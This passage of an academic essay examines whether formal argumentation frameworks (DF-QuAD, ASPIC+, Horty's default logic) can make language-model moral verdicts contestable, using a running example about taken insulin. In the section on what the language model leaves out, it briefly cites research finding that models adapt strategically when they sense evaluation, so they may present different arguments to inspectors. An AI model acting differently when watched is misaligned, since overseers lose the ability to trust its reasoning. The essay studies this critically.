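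The semantics in their main experiments is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It starts with the arguments that have no replies and works towards the claim. To evaluate an argument with base strength *v*, it first combines the final strengths of its attackers, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, into a single number:

*A* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ)

If there are no attackers, *A* is 0. The same formula combines the supporters into *S*. The final strength of the argument is then:

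- *v* + (1 − *v*)(*S* − *A*) if the supporters are at least as strong as the attackers
- *v* − *v*(*A* − *S*) if the attackers are stronger.

Suppose the claim that Hal may take Carla's insulin has a base strength of 0.5. The model supports it with the argument that Hal will otherwise die, which has a strength of 0.8, and attacks it with the argument that Carla may come to harm, which has a strength of 0.6. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the system accepts it.

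A user now adds a second attacker, also with strength 0.6, which says that Carla has not agreed to anyone entering her house. The combined strength of the attackers is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. This exceeds the supporter's 0.8, so the final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.48, and the system rejects the claim. The two attackers together outweigh a supporter stronger than either of them, which cannot happen under the proof standards that Walton and Gordon defined for Carneades. But the formula does not check that the attackers are independent. The verdict would have changed in the same way if the second attacker had merely reworded the argument about harm to Carla.

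The user could instead have answered the original attacker by adding an argument, with a strength of 0.5, that Carla has money to replace the insulin. This reduces the attacker's strength from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the claim's from 0.6 to 0.75. In the Dung graph of the same case, that argument defeated the attacker entirely. Here the attacker keeps some of its strength, which suits a case in which Hal is unsure whether Carla has the money.

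Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding or strengthening an argument for a claim cannot lower the claim's strength, and doing the same with an argument against the claim cannot raise it. An edit may have no effect. For example, adding an attacker changes nothing if another attacker already has a strength of 1. In their example of a successful edit, a user noticed bad reasoning in an attacking argument and reduced its strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrected the verdict from false to true.

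The guarantee applies equally to bad corrections. Hal could reduce the strength of the argument about harm to Carla to zero because he finds it inconvenient, and the strength of the claim would rise just as reliably. When the claim is factual, researchers can compare the new verdict with a known answer. A moral dispute may have no agreed answer, so to be a partner in the dialogue, a system must be able to object to corrections as well as accept them.

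### Tests of the combined systems

Freedman and colleagues tested their system on three sets of 500 claims, covering common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medicine. It was about as accurate as a language model asked to reason step by step in ordinary prose. They left tests with human users for later work. *MArgE* (2025) extends the approach by combining arguments from several language models, again to decide whether claims are true.

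*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application in which users can move a slider to change an argument's strength, add supporters and attackers, or upload documents for the model to draw on. The paper describes how the application works but reports no evaluation.

In these systems, a correction affects only the question at hand. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system in which a correction can also affect later cases. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes a general argument graph for each treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For each patient, the program removes the arguments that do not apply and calculates the strength of the rest. The researchers tested it on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, comparing its scores with recommendations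 from rules that an oncologist had helped write and reviewed. After looking at a single patient, they adjusted some argument strengths and clarified two descriptions. Agreement across all the patients rose from 80 to 88 per cent.

This is impressive for such a small edit, though the researchers made the edit themselves and deliberately chose a version of the system with room for improvement. A moral system could learn from a complaint in the same way. But an edit that changes every later case is in effect a new norm, and by Habermas's standard one user should not be able to introduce it without the agreement of everyone else it affects.

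*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these systems, a chat program from November 2026 whose language model accompanies its answers with an argument map. The map can follow Toulmin's layout, for example, or give arguments strengths calculated from their supporters and attackers. Other language models judge each map, and the original model repairs those that fail. When a user edits the strengths, the model must either adopt the changes or justify keeping its own map.

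In their demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request in one month to review a paper. The judges reject the first map because its two supporting arguments are not connected to the claim. The repaired map gives accepting the request a strength of 40 per cent. The researcher has more spare time than the model assumed, and correcting this raises the figure to 52 per cent. The model then redraws the map and drops an objection that the researcher answered in an accompanying note, and the figure rises to 63 per cent. The formula accounts for the first rise, while the second also depends on how the language model interpreted the note.

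Nowak and colleagues tested two language models on everyday situations, expert-level exam questions and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy with the maps was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but stayed within about five percentage points of it. They switched off the judges for this test and have not yet measured whether the judges agree with people or whether the maps help users find errors.

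These tests show that a language model can write out arguments in a formal structure without losing much accuracy on questions with a known correct answer. None of them concerned moral questions, so they do not show that people who contest a moral verdict end up with a better one. Researchers have tested language models' moral arguments in separate studies, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) warns that training can make a model's moral decisions more consistent without making them better.

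### What the language model leaves out

An obvious objection to all these designs is that the formal part checks only what the language model wrote down. Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation because the verdict is calculated from it, but the graph explains only that last step, not why the model wrote those arguments or gave them those strengths. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that a map shows the model's stated reasoning, "not its internal computation". *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) adds that such a framework requires a base strength between 0 and 1 but does not determine its value, and that a numerically stable result is not necessarily a valid decision.

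In Freedman and colleagues' tests on medical claims, their strongest model, GPT-4o, was right 85 per cent of the time when they asked it directly. The system was right 83 per cent of the time when it used one argument on each side and took the model's own confidence as the starting point. Accuracy fell to 74 per cent when the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that only the written arguments counted. The model evidently had useful information that did not get into the arguments or their strengths.

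In a moral case, the information left out could be a prejudice. Suppose the case against Hal's taking the insulin is stronger than the case for it, at 0.8 to 0.6. From a neutral starting confidence of 0.5, the claim that he may take it falls to 0.4, and the system rejects it. If the model's starting confidence is 0.9, the claim falls only to 0.72, and the system accepts it. The model's unexplained opinion has then decided the question. A designer can prevent this by fixing the starting confidence at 0.5, but the opinion could still influence which arguments the model writes and how it rates them.

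A defender can reply that people also give only some of their reasons, and that others can judge those reasons without knowing what the speaker was thinking. If a machine acts on the calculated verdict, the graph is the basis of its action, and Carla can dispute it without understanding how the language model works. The reply is weaker for Glassbox, where the map accompanies an answer that the language model writes. Nowak and colleagues still plan to test how faithful the maps are.

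The reply also does little about missing arguments, which nobody can dispute until somebody notices the omission. Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which speakers seek agreement through reasons, from strategic action, in which they seek only a result. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) uses these terms to conclude that language-model agents adapt strategically when the setting suggests that an institution is evaluating them. If so, a model may write different arguments for an inspector than it would for Hal.

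Designers can reduce the dependence on one model by using several models to contribute arguments, as in *MArgE*, and a separate model to rate them, as *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests. But models with similar training may omit the same arguments, and none has information about how much money Carla has or what she would mind most. The people affected can supply what is missing only if they can join the discussion. ArgLLM-App currently supports one user at a time, so Hal could correct the graph, but Carla could not reply to him in it.

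## What is lost when a moral plea becomes a graph

If Carla could reply to Hal's graph, she would do so in ordinary language, and a person or a program would have to translate her words. Sceptics think that such a translation discards things that matter morally. One way to find out is to follow a single plea through every stage. Suppose Hal has taken the insulin and recovered, and can afford to replace it. Carla writes to him:

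> You took my last insulin while I was out. We've been friends for twenty years, Hal, and you can't have forgotten that winter. Did you think I would have said no? You could at least have left a note. Please bring me some more today.

The verdict at stake is what Hal owes her, which might be insulin, an apology, both or neither.

### From text to statements

The translator first rewrites the plea as statements that can be true or false:

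1. Hal took Carla's last insulin while she was out.
2. Hal and Carla have been friends for twenty years.
3. Hal remembers that winter.
4. Carla would have agreed if Hal had asked.
5. Hal could have left a note.
6. Hal should bring Carla more insulin today.

Statement 4 comes from a question. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, analysed the arguments in 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration, treating the content of a rhetorical question as something the author has said outright. Doing the same here is sensible, but the resulting statement no longer clearly supports either side. Carla uses the question to accuse Hal of not trusting her, but Hal can use statement 4 just as well, by arguing that if she would have agreed, he did not act against her will.

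The graph also loses the reproach. Statement 5 reports an option that Hal had but does not blame him for not taking it. It also omits "at least", which implied that even a note would have been less than Carla expected. Her final request has become a claim about duty, which could change the verdict, because Hal would wrong her by refusing to pay a debt but not by refusing a favour. The word "please" does not settle which she is asking for, since people also use it when they demand their money back. The speech-act labels of Inference Anchoring Theory would preserve some of these differences.

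A program may lose more. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, turn sentences into logic through abstract meaning representation, a notation designed to give sentences with similar meanings the same structure. The notation does not represent tense, articles, quotation marks, or the difference between singular and plural. Without tense, the complaint that Hal could have left a note looks the same as the suggestion that he could leave one now. The suggestion implies no past wrong, so it gives him no reason to apologise.

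### From statements to premises and conclusions

Next, the translator decides which statements support which. Statement 1 supports statement 6 but does not entail it, so Carla's argument is an enthymeme, an argument with a premise or conclusion left unsaid. *Understanding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2024) notes that this is usual, because speakers rely on what their listeners already know. That knowledge can be almost universal, such as that a dropped egg will probably break, or shared by very few people, such as an experience that one old friend alludes to when talking to another.

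"That winter" is an allusion of the second kind. Hal may have promised Carla that winter never again to hide how ill he was, in which case he has broken his word. Or she may have shared her last insulin with him, which would have given him good reason to count on her consent. An outsider cannot tell, and will probably leave statement 3 out of the analysis, although it could settle whether Hal wronged her.

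For the other gaps, the translator needs a test of when enough has been filled in. Pastor and Oostdijk use entailment, which means adding premises until the conclusion follows by classical logic. They point out that this test is too easy to pass, since anyone can add the premise "if Hal took Carla's last insulin, he should bring her more today", and the conclusion then follows without any explanation of why he should. They therefore use entailment only to check that no step is missing, and also require the added conditional to fit an argumentation scheme. A reconstruction that passes both tests can still misread the author. The translator may then refute a straw man, a weaker argument than the one the author made.

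Carla's argument has at least two plausible completions:

- She needs insulin to stay alive, and whoever takes what someone needs to stay alive must replace it.
- The insulin was her property, and whoever takes someone's property must replace it.

Both readings entail statement 6. But suppose a clinic gives Carla a free supply that morning. On the first reading Hal no longer has to bring her any, while on the second he still does.

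*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, another paper by Feng and Hunter (2026), indicates how much a translator has to supply. They took 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts, divided equally into pairs where one statement supported the other, pairs where one opposed the other, and unrelated pairs. For the supporting and opposing pairs, they told a language model the relation and asked it to write the missing premises. A program then translated everything into logic and checked which relation held. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The program was right 42.6 per cent of the time with no added premises, 51.2 per cent with one, and 55.5 per cent with a chain of four. A fifth step made it slightly worse. Even the best result was wrong for nearly half the pairs, although the model had been told the relation for two-thirds of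 them.

One of their examples also shows that adding detail can change an argument. The original argument is that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they produce a lot of odour. When the model could add one premise, it wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When it could add six, it wrote that odour is a sign of poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health, and so on. Evidence that the gases are harmless would refute the longer argument but not the shorter one.

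Human readers disagree about such gaps too. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators judged whether each tweet contained an enthymeme on a controversial point. Their agreement was 0.516, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In an earlier study that Pastor and Oostdijk cite, annotators wrote the missing premises in their own words, and their wordings overlapped by only 32 per cent. That figure probably understates their agreement, since two people can word the same premise differently.

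The usual remedy for disagreement among readers is a majority vote. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) object that this erases real differences in interpretation. Their models for detecting enthymemes never scored much above 0.67 out of 1, however much data they used, so they built a model that predicts how readers' votes will divide. That is better for describing how people read a text. But if three out of five strangers hear an accusation in Carla's question, their votes are only indirect evidence of what she meant.

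### From premises to ASPIC+ arguments

Suppose the translator settles on two arguments:

- *Replacement*: Hal took Carla's last insulin, and she needs it to stay alive, so he should bring her more today.
- *Apology*: Hal could have left his old friend a note, so he wronged her by leaving without a word, so he owes her an apology.

Carla never stated the second conclusion. ASPIC+ also requires choices that her plea leaves open, such as which premises Hal may dispute and which steps allow exceptions.

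There are more choices to make when Hal answers, "I was dying." Modgil discusses a similar reply in *Revisiting Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. One speaker argues that newspapers should not report an affair of Tony Blair's, because Blair is no longer a public figure and the information is private and not in the public interest. The other replies that Blair is the UN's envoy for the Middle East. This reply might attack any of the three premises, the conclusion, or the inference from the premises to the conclusion.

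Hal's answer is just as unclear. He may mean that he could not have left a note, that leaving without a word did not wrong Carla, or that a dying man need not replace what he takes. On the first two readings he still owes her insulin, and on the third he claims to owe her nothing. Modgil solves this problem by continuing the conversation. The first speaker asks why Blair's appointment is a reason to publish, and the other explains that it brings the affair into the public interest. The translator then knows which premise to attack.

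The type of rule can matter as much as the target. In another of Modgil's examples, Joe dislikes Jack, and there is a nail in Jack's antique coffee table, which suggests that Joe hammered it in. But Joe has no arms, so he cannot use a hammer and did not do it. If the step from the dislike and the nail to Joe's guilt is defeasible, the two arguments rebut each other and Joe's defence is at least defensible. If the translator makes that step strict, nothing can rebut its conclusion, and the defence fails. Nobody in the conversation said which type of rule was meant, so the translator's choice between → and ⇒ determines whether Joe is judged guilty.

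### From arguments to arrows

The last stage keeps only a name for each argument and an arrow for each successful attack. Prakken and de Winter object in *Abstraction in Argumentation* that this discards claims, reasons and grounds, and that people who translate conversations straight into such graphs get arbitrary results. Their example is a hike that three friends will cancel only if it rains. Tom says they should go because they have time. Ben says they should cancel because clouds are a sign of rain. Tom answers that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds are not mist but will not grow, so the day will be cloudy but dry and they can go.

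| How the modeller encodes the conversation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Each speech attacks the one before it | Cancel the hike |
| The same, with arrows for support and an attack by Dan on Ben | Go |
| ASPIC+ arguments built from the speakers' statements | Going and cancelling are both defensible |

In the first encoding, nothing attacks Dan's speech, so it is *in*. Tom's reply is therefore *out*, Ben's argument is *in*, and the hike is off, although Dan spoke in favour of going. The researchers who devised the second encoding blamed Dung's theory for this result, but Prakken and de Winter blame the translation. They prefer the third verdict because the friends never settled what the weather would be.

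The same could happen to Carla's plea. If a modeller represented the whole plea as a single node, Hal's truthful answer that he had been too ill to write a note would defeat all of it, including the request for insulin.

Bare graphs can also make a false principle look obvious. Some researchers hold that an argument is better justified when more arguments defend it. Suppose Hal says he left a note and Carla replies that she found none. In one version of the story, the note turns up behind the fridge. In another, two neighbours each think they saw him writing it. Counting defenders favours the second version, even though Carla can question the neighbours' memories and can hardly question a note she is holding. Prakken and de Winter point out that the principle assumes all the defenders are equally open to attack, and a bare graph does not record whether they are.

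Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, finds that most of the proposed principles fail if strength means how hard opponents will find an argument to attack as the discussion continues. Strength in this sense differs from how well the premises support the conclusion and from how persuasive the argument is. Carla's mention of her friendship with Hal may make her plea more persuasive while also giving him one more thing to dispute. A single strength value for each node cannot represent both effects.

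Even when the ASPIC+ arguments are right, this stage loses the record of which arguments contain which others. *Abstract Argumentation with Subargument Relations* (Liao, 2026) studies subarguments, the smaller arguments from which a larger one is built. *Apology* contains the argument that Hal wronged Carla, which in turn contains the premise that he could have left a note. Suppose Hal says he was too ill to write, and Carla answers that he was well enough to lock the door behind him. In the bare graph, his reply attacks the premise and both arguments built on it, her answer attacks his reply, and all her arguments are accepted.

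Liao proves that replacing subargument relations with arrows in this way preserves the extensions under all the standard semantics. But different sets of arguments can produce the same graph, so no method that uses only the graph can always recover why an argument is acceptable. There are two ways to understand *Apology*, for example:

- Hal should apologise because he wronged Carla.
- Hal should apologise because friends do so when they have left each other in the dark, whether or not anyone was at fault.

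On the second understanding, *Apology* rests directly on the missing note and does not contain the argument that Hal wronged her. Both understandings give the same graph and the same set of acceptable arguments. But if someone argues convincingly that a man in Hal's condition cannot wrong anybody by forgetting to leave a note, *Apology* fails on the first understanding and survives on the second.

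The loss therefore doesn't change the current verdict, but it can affect the next one. It also matters to Carla immediately, because an apology that admits a wrong is different from one that is merely considerate. A program that keeps the ASPIC+ arguments can rebuild the graph whenever someone adds to the discussion, so the problem arises mainly in systems that store or display only the arrows.

### Losses that more notation can repair

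Researchers have richer formalisms for most of what went missing. Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues (2017) describe abstract dialectical frameworks, which generalise Dung's graphs by giving each node its own condition for acceptance, so that a link can represent support as well as attack. Other additions would preserve other parts of the plea, but some of them only provide a place for an answer that somebody has to find:

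| What has gone | How a formalism could keep it | What an interpreter must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Carla is asking, demanding or reproaching | Labels for speech acts | Whether her last sentence asks for a favour or claims a debt |
| Tense | A logic that includes times | Nothing, in this plea |
| The unstated premise | A scheme with an empty slot | Whether she is appealing to her need or her property |
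| "That winter" | A further premise | What happened, and what it means to them |
| The target of Hal's answer | The three kinds of attack | Which one he intended |
| What *Apology* depends on | Subargument relations | Nothing, once someone has written out the arguments |

The rows marked "nothing" are engineering problems. In the other rows, more notation makes the gap visible but does not close it, which is why Carneades depends on its user's intuitions.

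Language models can now do much of the interpreting. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), some language-model agents write Carneades structures and others review them. Repeated review raised the share of acceptable structures from 34.6 to 91.3 per cent. This is strong evidence that review catches mistakes, but reviewers who have only Carla's text cannot know what happened that winter. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), however, a language model turns the user's plain-English request into a proposed formal rule, which the user sees both as a sentence and in formal notation. Carla could then reject a rule about property if she had been thinking of her health.

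But asking her would not always reveal which premise she originally meant. She may have had neither in mind when she wrote, and may work out which one she holds only when somebody asks. The formal version would then not be a neutral record of her plea, because it would record a position that the translation helped her reach, although this may be good for both of them.

### What discarding achieves

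Formalists can reply that abstraction is useful because it leaves out detail. Prakken and de Winter call it indispensable, since it lets researchers compare very different logics and prove a result once for a whole class of systems. Dung's account of how an argument can be defended, for example, does not depend on whether the argument is about insulin or something else.

There is also a moral case for leaving details out. Whether Hal must replace the insulin should not depend on how movingly Carla writes. It should not depend on their friendship either, because a stranger would have the same claim on him if he had taken her last supply. *Replacement* omits both, which protects people who plead badly or have no history with the person they are asking. But the friendship matters a great deal to *Apology*, since a stranger could hardly complain that Hal had failed to trust her.

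The same detail can therefore be irrelevant to one question and decisive for another, even within five sentences. Prakken and de Winter conclude that nobody can choose the right level of abstraction before inspecting the arguments and their context. They add that the original arguments are always available in real applications, so anyone who works only with the graph is choosing to ignore them. A designer could instead compute the verdict from the graph and link every node to the words it came from. If Carla then saw that "that winter" was not linked to any node, she could tell the machine what Hal had promised her.

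## Whether the context-dependence of moral reasons can be written down

Even if Carla tells the machine what Hal promised her, the promise may not bind him, because promises do not bind in every context. In a simpler case, Carla says she has a hospital appointment on Friday, and Hal promises to lend her his car. His promise is normally a reason to lend it. But if she invented the appointment to get a day at the seaside, many people would say the promise gives him no reason at all.

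Reason holism, which generalises this judgement, is the view that a fact can be a reason for an act in one context and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Atomists hold that a reason has the same force in every context. Toulmin thought that standards of argument vary between fields, but holists think the force of a reason can vary from case to case within ethics. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has used holism to defend moral particularism, which denies that moral thought depends on principles. Formal models consist largely of general rules, so particularism threatens them directly.

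### From holism to particularism

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy distinguishes several ways in which a fact can matter:

| Role | What the fact does | In Hal's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Counts for or against the act | He promised to lend the car |
| Enabler | Allows another fact to be a reason | Carla told the truth about the appointment |
| Disabler | Stops another fact from being a reason | She invented the appointment |
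| Intensifier | Strengthens a reason | She turned down a lift because of his promise |
| Attenuator | Weakens a reason | She could easily take the bus |

Carla's honesty is not itself a reason for Hal to lend her the car, since he has no reason to lend it to everyone who tells him the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* makes the same point about a coerced promise. The coercion disables the promise as a reason, but may have no weight of its own.

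Dancy starts from the usual idea of a moral principle as a statement that some kind of fact always counts the same way. If holism is true, few kinds of fact do, and perhaps none. People nevertheless judge particular cases well, so their skill must be something other than applying principles. An older argument reaches a similar conclusion differently. On some readings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ewing argued in 1929 that only two principled conceptions of morality were plausible and that neither was defensible.

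Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two versions of the view. The stronger version denies that there are any defensible moral principles. The more cautious version allows that there may be some, but treats them as crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

The argument has a gap, because a principle can mention disablers. "A promise is a reason to do what you promised, unless the other person obtained it by fraud" is general, yet it makes the promise a reason in some contexts and not in others. Dancy accepts that such principles are possible, but thinks it would be an extraordinary accident if they captured the whole of morality. A sceptic about formal models could therefore be making a logical claim, that general rules cannot represent reasons that depend on context, or a practical one, that nobody can write down enough of the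 rules for a machine to rely on them.

### A rule that excludes another rule

Horty (2012) answers the logical claim in *Reasons as Defaults*, using a logic of default rules, another name for defeasible rules. Horty writes them with the arrow →, which in ASPIC+ marks a strict rule. Hal's situation needs three:

- δ₁ = P → L: Hal promised to lend the car, so he should lend it.
- δ₂ = N → ¬L: Hal wants the car himself, so he should not lend it.
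- δ₃ = F → Out(δ₁): Carla obtained the promise by fraud, so rule δ₁ is out of play.

The agent also has a set of known facts, *W*, and a priority ordering. Here δ₂ < δ₁, meaning that the rule about promises is stronger than the rule about convenience. A scenario is a set of rules that the agent might act on. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, defines which scenarios are acceptable in terms of four properties:

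- A rule is triggered if the facts and the scenario's conclusions together entail its premise, and do not entail that the rule is out.
- A rule is conflicted if they entail the opposite of its conclusion.
- A rule is defeated if a stronger triggered rule has a contrary conclusion.
- A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

An acceptable scenario contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. Horty adds a condition to prevent circular support, as when the rule A → A justifies itself, but this condition makes no difference here.

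Suppose first that Carla is honest, so *W* contains P and N. Rules δ₁ and δ₂ are both triggered, and the stronger δ₁ defeats δ₂. The only acceptable scenario is {δ₁}, and Hal should lend the car. If F is added to the facts, δ₃ is triggered and its conclusion excludes δ₁ from consideration, so δ₁ is no longer triggered and cannot defeat δ₂. The only acceptable scenario is then {δ₂, δ₃}, and Hal should keep the car.

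Exclusion can itself have exceptions. Suppose Hal saw through the lie and promised anyway, because he thought Carla deserved a day out. A fourth rule, δ₄ = K → Out(δ₃), excludes the fraud rule. The acceptable scenario becomes {δ₁, δ₄}, and Hal should lend the car after all.

Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered rule. Hal's promise is therefore a reason when Carla is honest, not a reason when she lies, and a reason again when he sees through the lie. The rules are the same in all three cases, and only the facts differ. This shows that holism doesn't entail particularism.

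Holism also allows the same fact to be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. Someone might think that a promise obtained by fraud is a reason against doing what one promised, because keeping it rewards the liar. Horty's system can represent this simple thought, though clumsily, with three extra rules: P → ¬L, a rule that normally excludes it, and a rule that excludes the second rule in cases of fraud. The promise is then a reason for lending if it was obtained honestly and a reason against lending if it was obtained by fraud.

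A promise can also exclude other reasons. In an example that Horty takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school, and has promised to consider only his son's interests. The school would give the boy a good education, but choosing it would help undermine public education. The promise excludes the effect on public education from Colin's decision without showing that it is unimportant, so he should choose the school.

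### The same fraud as an attack and as a change of weight

In ASPIC+, the three rules produce three arguments. The arguments from the promise and from Hal's convenience rebut each other, but with the same preference only the promise argument defeats the convenience argument. The argument from fraud undercuts the argument from the promise. The resulting graph is a chain in which Fraud attacks Promise and Promise attacks Convenience. Fraud is *in*, Promise is *out* and Convenience is *in*, so Hal should keep the car.

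In the model of weighted reasons, suppose the promise has a weight of 3 and Hal's convenience a weight of 2. If Carla is honest, lending the car wins by 3 to 2. Fraud is an undercutter, which reduces the promise's weight to 0, so if she has committed fraud, keeping the car wins by 2 to 0.

All three treatments give the same verdict, but they represent the case differently:

| | Horty's default theory | ASPIC+ | Weighted reasons |
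|---|---|---|---|
| What the fraud does | Prevents the rule about promises from being triggered | Undercuts the argument from the promise | Reduces the promise's weight to 0 |
| What remains of the promise | A fact that is not a reason | An argument labelled *out* | A consideration with no weight |
| How a half-truth could count | By lowering the rule's priority | By lowering the argument's rank, in extended versions | By reducing the weight by some amount |
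| Whether the promise can become a reason against | Yes, with further rules | Yes, with further rules | Not through modifiers |

The second row matters for what Hal owes Carla afterwards. If he breaks an honest promise to her in order to take a dying neighbour to hospital, he has a good excuse but should still apologise and perhaps pay for her taxi. If she lied to him, he owes her nothing. In a Dung graph the promise is *out* in both cases, so a machine that kept only the labels could not determine whether an apology is due. Horty's theory and the full ASPIC+ arguments both preserve the difference.

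The third row matters when Carla has exaggerated. Suppose she does have an appointment but could easily take the bus, which reduces the promise's weight by 2. Lending now loses to Hal's convenience, 1 to 2. But if Hal doesn't want the car himself, lending wins 1 to 0 and he must still lend it, whereas after an outright fraud the score would be 0 to 0 and he could do as he liked. Horty's system can lower the priority of a rule, but priority matters only when rules conflict.

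Several philosophers, including Dancy, have suggested that excluding a reason is the extreme case of reducing its weight. Horty once defined an excluded reason as one whose priority is below some threshold, but he now objects that this would also exclude every weaker reason. In his example, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel says to ignore the major. The captain's order should then stand, although captains rank below majors. Sometimes weaker reasons should be excluded too. If an expert tells you that one mathematician is too unreliable to trust, you should also disregard a less reliable one. Horty handles cases like this by adding a rule.

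The objection works against a theory that keeps the original ranking after excluding a reason, but not against the model of Alcaraz and colleagues. In that model, the colonel's order would reduce the final weight of the major's order to 0 and leave the weight of the captain's order unchanged.

Horty and ASPIC+ both have more trouble with how good the evidence of fraud has to be. In both systems, a weak argument can exclude a strong reason, so Hal could escape a serious promise by citing a rumour that Carla made up the appointment. Horty tentatively suggests protecting a rule by adding to its conclusion the claim that the rule itself is not excluded. The rumour and the promise are then in ordinary conflict, which the stronger rule wins. By Horty's own definitions, however, a second scenario is also acceptable, in which the rumour excludes the promise and the promise therefore cannot defeat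 it. The repair still allows Hal to choose this second scenario.

### Weights that change with the options

Context includes the available alternatives as well as facts about the promise, as a case devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm shows. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can keep your promise, stand and watch, or save the child and suffer severe burns. If you could only save the child or watch, you would be allowed to watch, because avoiding the burns is a strong justification. But you may not watch when you could keep your promise, even though the promise matters far less than the child's life.

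*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker that explains this. Each reason has a justifying weight, which helps to make an option permissible, and a requiring weight, which helps to make its alternative impermissible. An option is permissible if its justifying weight against each alternative is at least as great as that alternative's requiring weight. Against saving the child, watching has a justifying weight of 500 and the rescue has a requiring weight of 100, so watching passes. Against keeping the promise, watching has no justifying weight, because you avoid the burns either way, and the promise has a requiring weight of 25, so watching fails.

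If avoiding the burns kept its weight of 500 in every comparison, watching would pass both tests. Yu and colleagues make constant weights a separate condition, which they call weight independence. A designer can adopt it for convenience or drop it when it gives the wrong answer, as it does here.

### What counts as a reason

These systems all need a way to separate reasons from conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome holds that a fact is a reason because of its role in explaining what someone ought to do. That role has to be specific, since Carla's honesty also helps explain why Hal ought to lend the car. Roughly, reasons are the facts weighed against each other in the explanation, and her honesty is not one of them.

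Jackson, Luck and Black, in *Modelling Moral Debate using Reason-based Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2023), combine Broome's concept with an extended form of abstract argumentation. They demonstrate it on a debate about trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it, typically towards one person. They observe that moral debate is hard to formalise because there are no universal criteria for assessing moral reasoning, and they define a game that involves human moral judgements. The combination makes sense because a bare Dung graph cannot represent the difference between a reason and a condition. But Broome's concept does not specify which facts a machine should weigh, and a system that relies on people's judgements takes its answer to that question from them.

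An atomist could avoid the distinction by moving the condition into the reason, saying that the real reason is an honestly obtained promise and that this always counts in favour. In Horty's notation the rule becomes P ∧ ¬F → L. It gives the same verdict as the original rule when Hal knows whether Carla lied. When he does not know, the facts do not entail ¬F, so the new rule isn't triggered and he has no reason to lend the car until he has proved her honesty. Under the original rule, the promise counts until someone establishes fraud. H. L. A. Hart noticed the same structure in the law of contract. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, some conditions can defeat a contract that satisfies the standard definition, and judges have to decide on the incomplete facts that the parties present.

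Knoks's *Moral Principles* compares three ways of writing such rules. Contributory principles only add weight to one side. Hedged principles state what you ought to do and list the exceptions. Mixed principles add weight and also list exceptions. With contributory principles alone, fraud can only be a stronger reason against lending the car, so Hal would still have some reason to lend it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a design for artificial moral agents that uses a version of Horty's logic in which priorities are fixed and no rule can exclude another. This version has the same limitation unless the designer writes the exception into the rule's premise.

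Knoks proves that the three forms are more closely related than philosophers usually suppose. If every conflict has a resolution, one can convert any set of hedged principles into mixed ones that give the same reasons and verdicts. One can also convert contributory principles into hedged ones whose exceptions mention only opposing considerations. This second conversion adds to each rule the premise of every opposing rule that is at least as strong, so the principle about promises would have to mention drowning children, dying neighbours and everything else that can override a promise. Knoks accepts that realistic hedges would be longer than those in the examples, and cites the worry that they might become incredibly complex.

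### The exceptions nobody has listed

Particularists can accept all these constructions and still raise the difficulty of Govier's hypnotised shopkeeper, which is that someone has to notice an exception before a rule can represent it. Someone had to realise that fraud voids a promise, and the list of such exceptions may be endless. Duress also voids a promise, and so may drunkenness, a misunderstanding, a change in circumstances that neither person imagined, or the fact that the promised act is a crime.

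A formalist could replace the list with one general rule that excludes any promise the speaker did not make freely and knowingly. This rule is short and covers cases nobody has thought of. But someone must decide whether Hal promised knowingly if Carla exaggerated her need for the car, or if she told the truth but let him assume something false. Govier's point about rules applies here, since a more abstract rule needs more judgement to apply.

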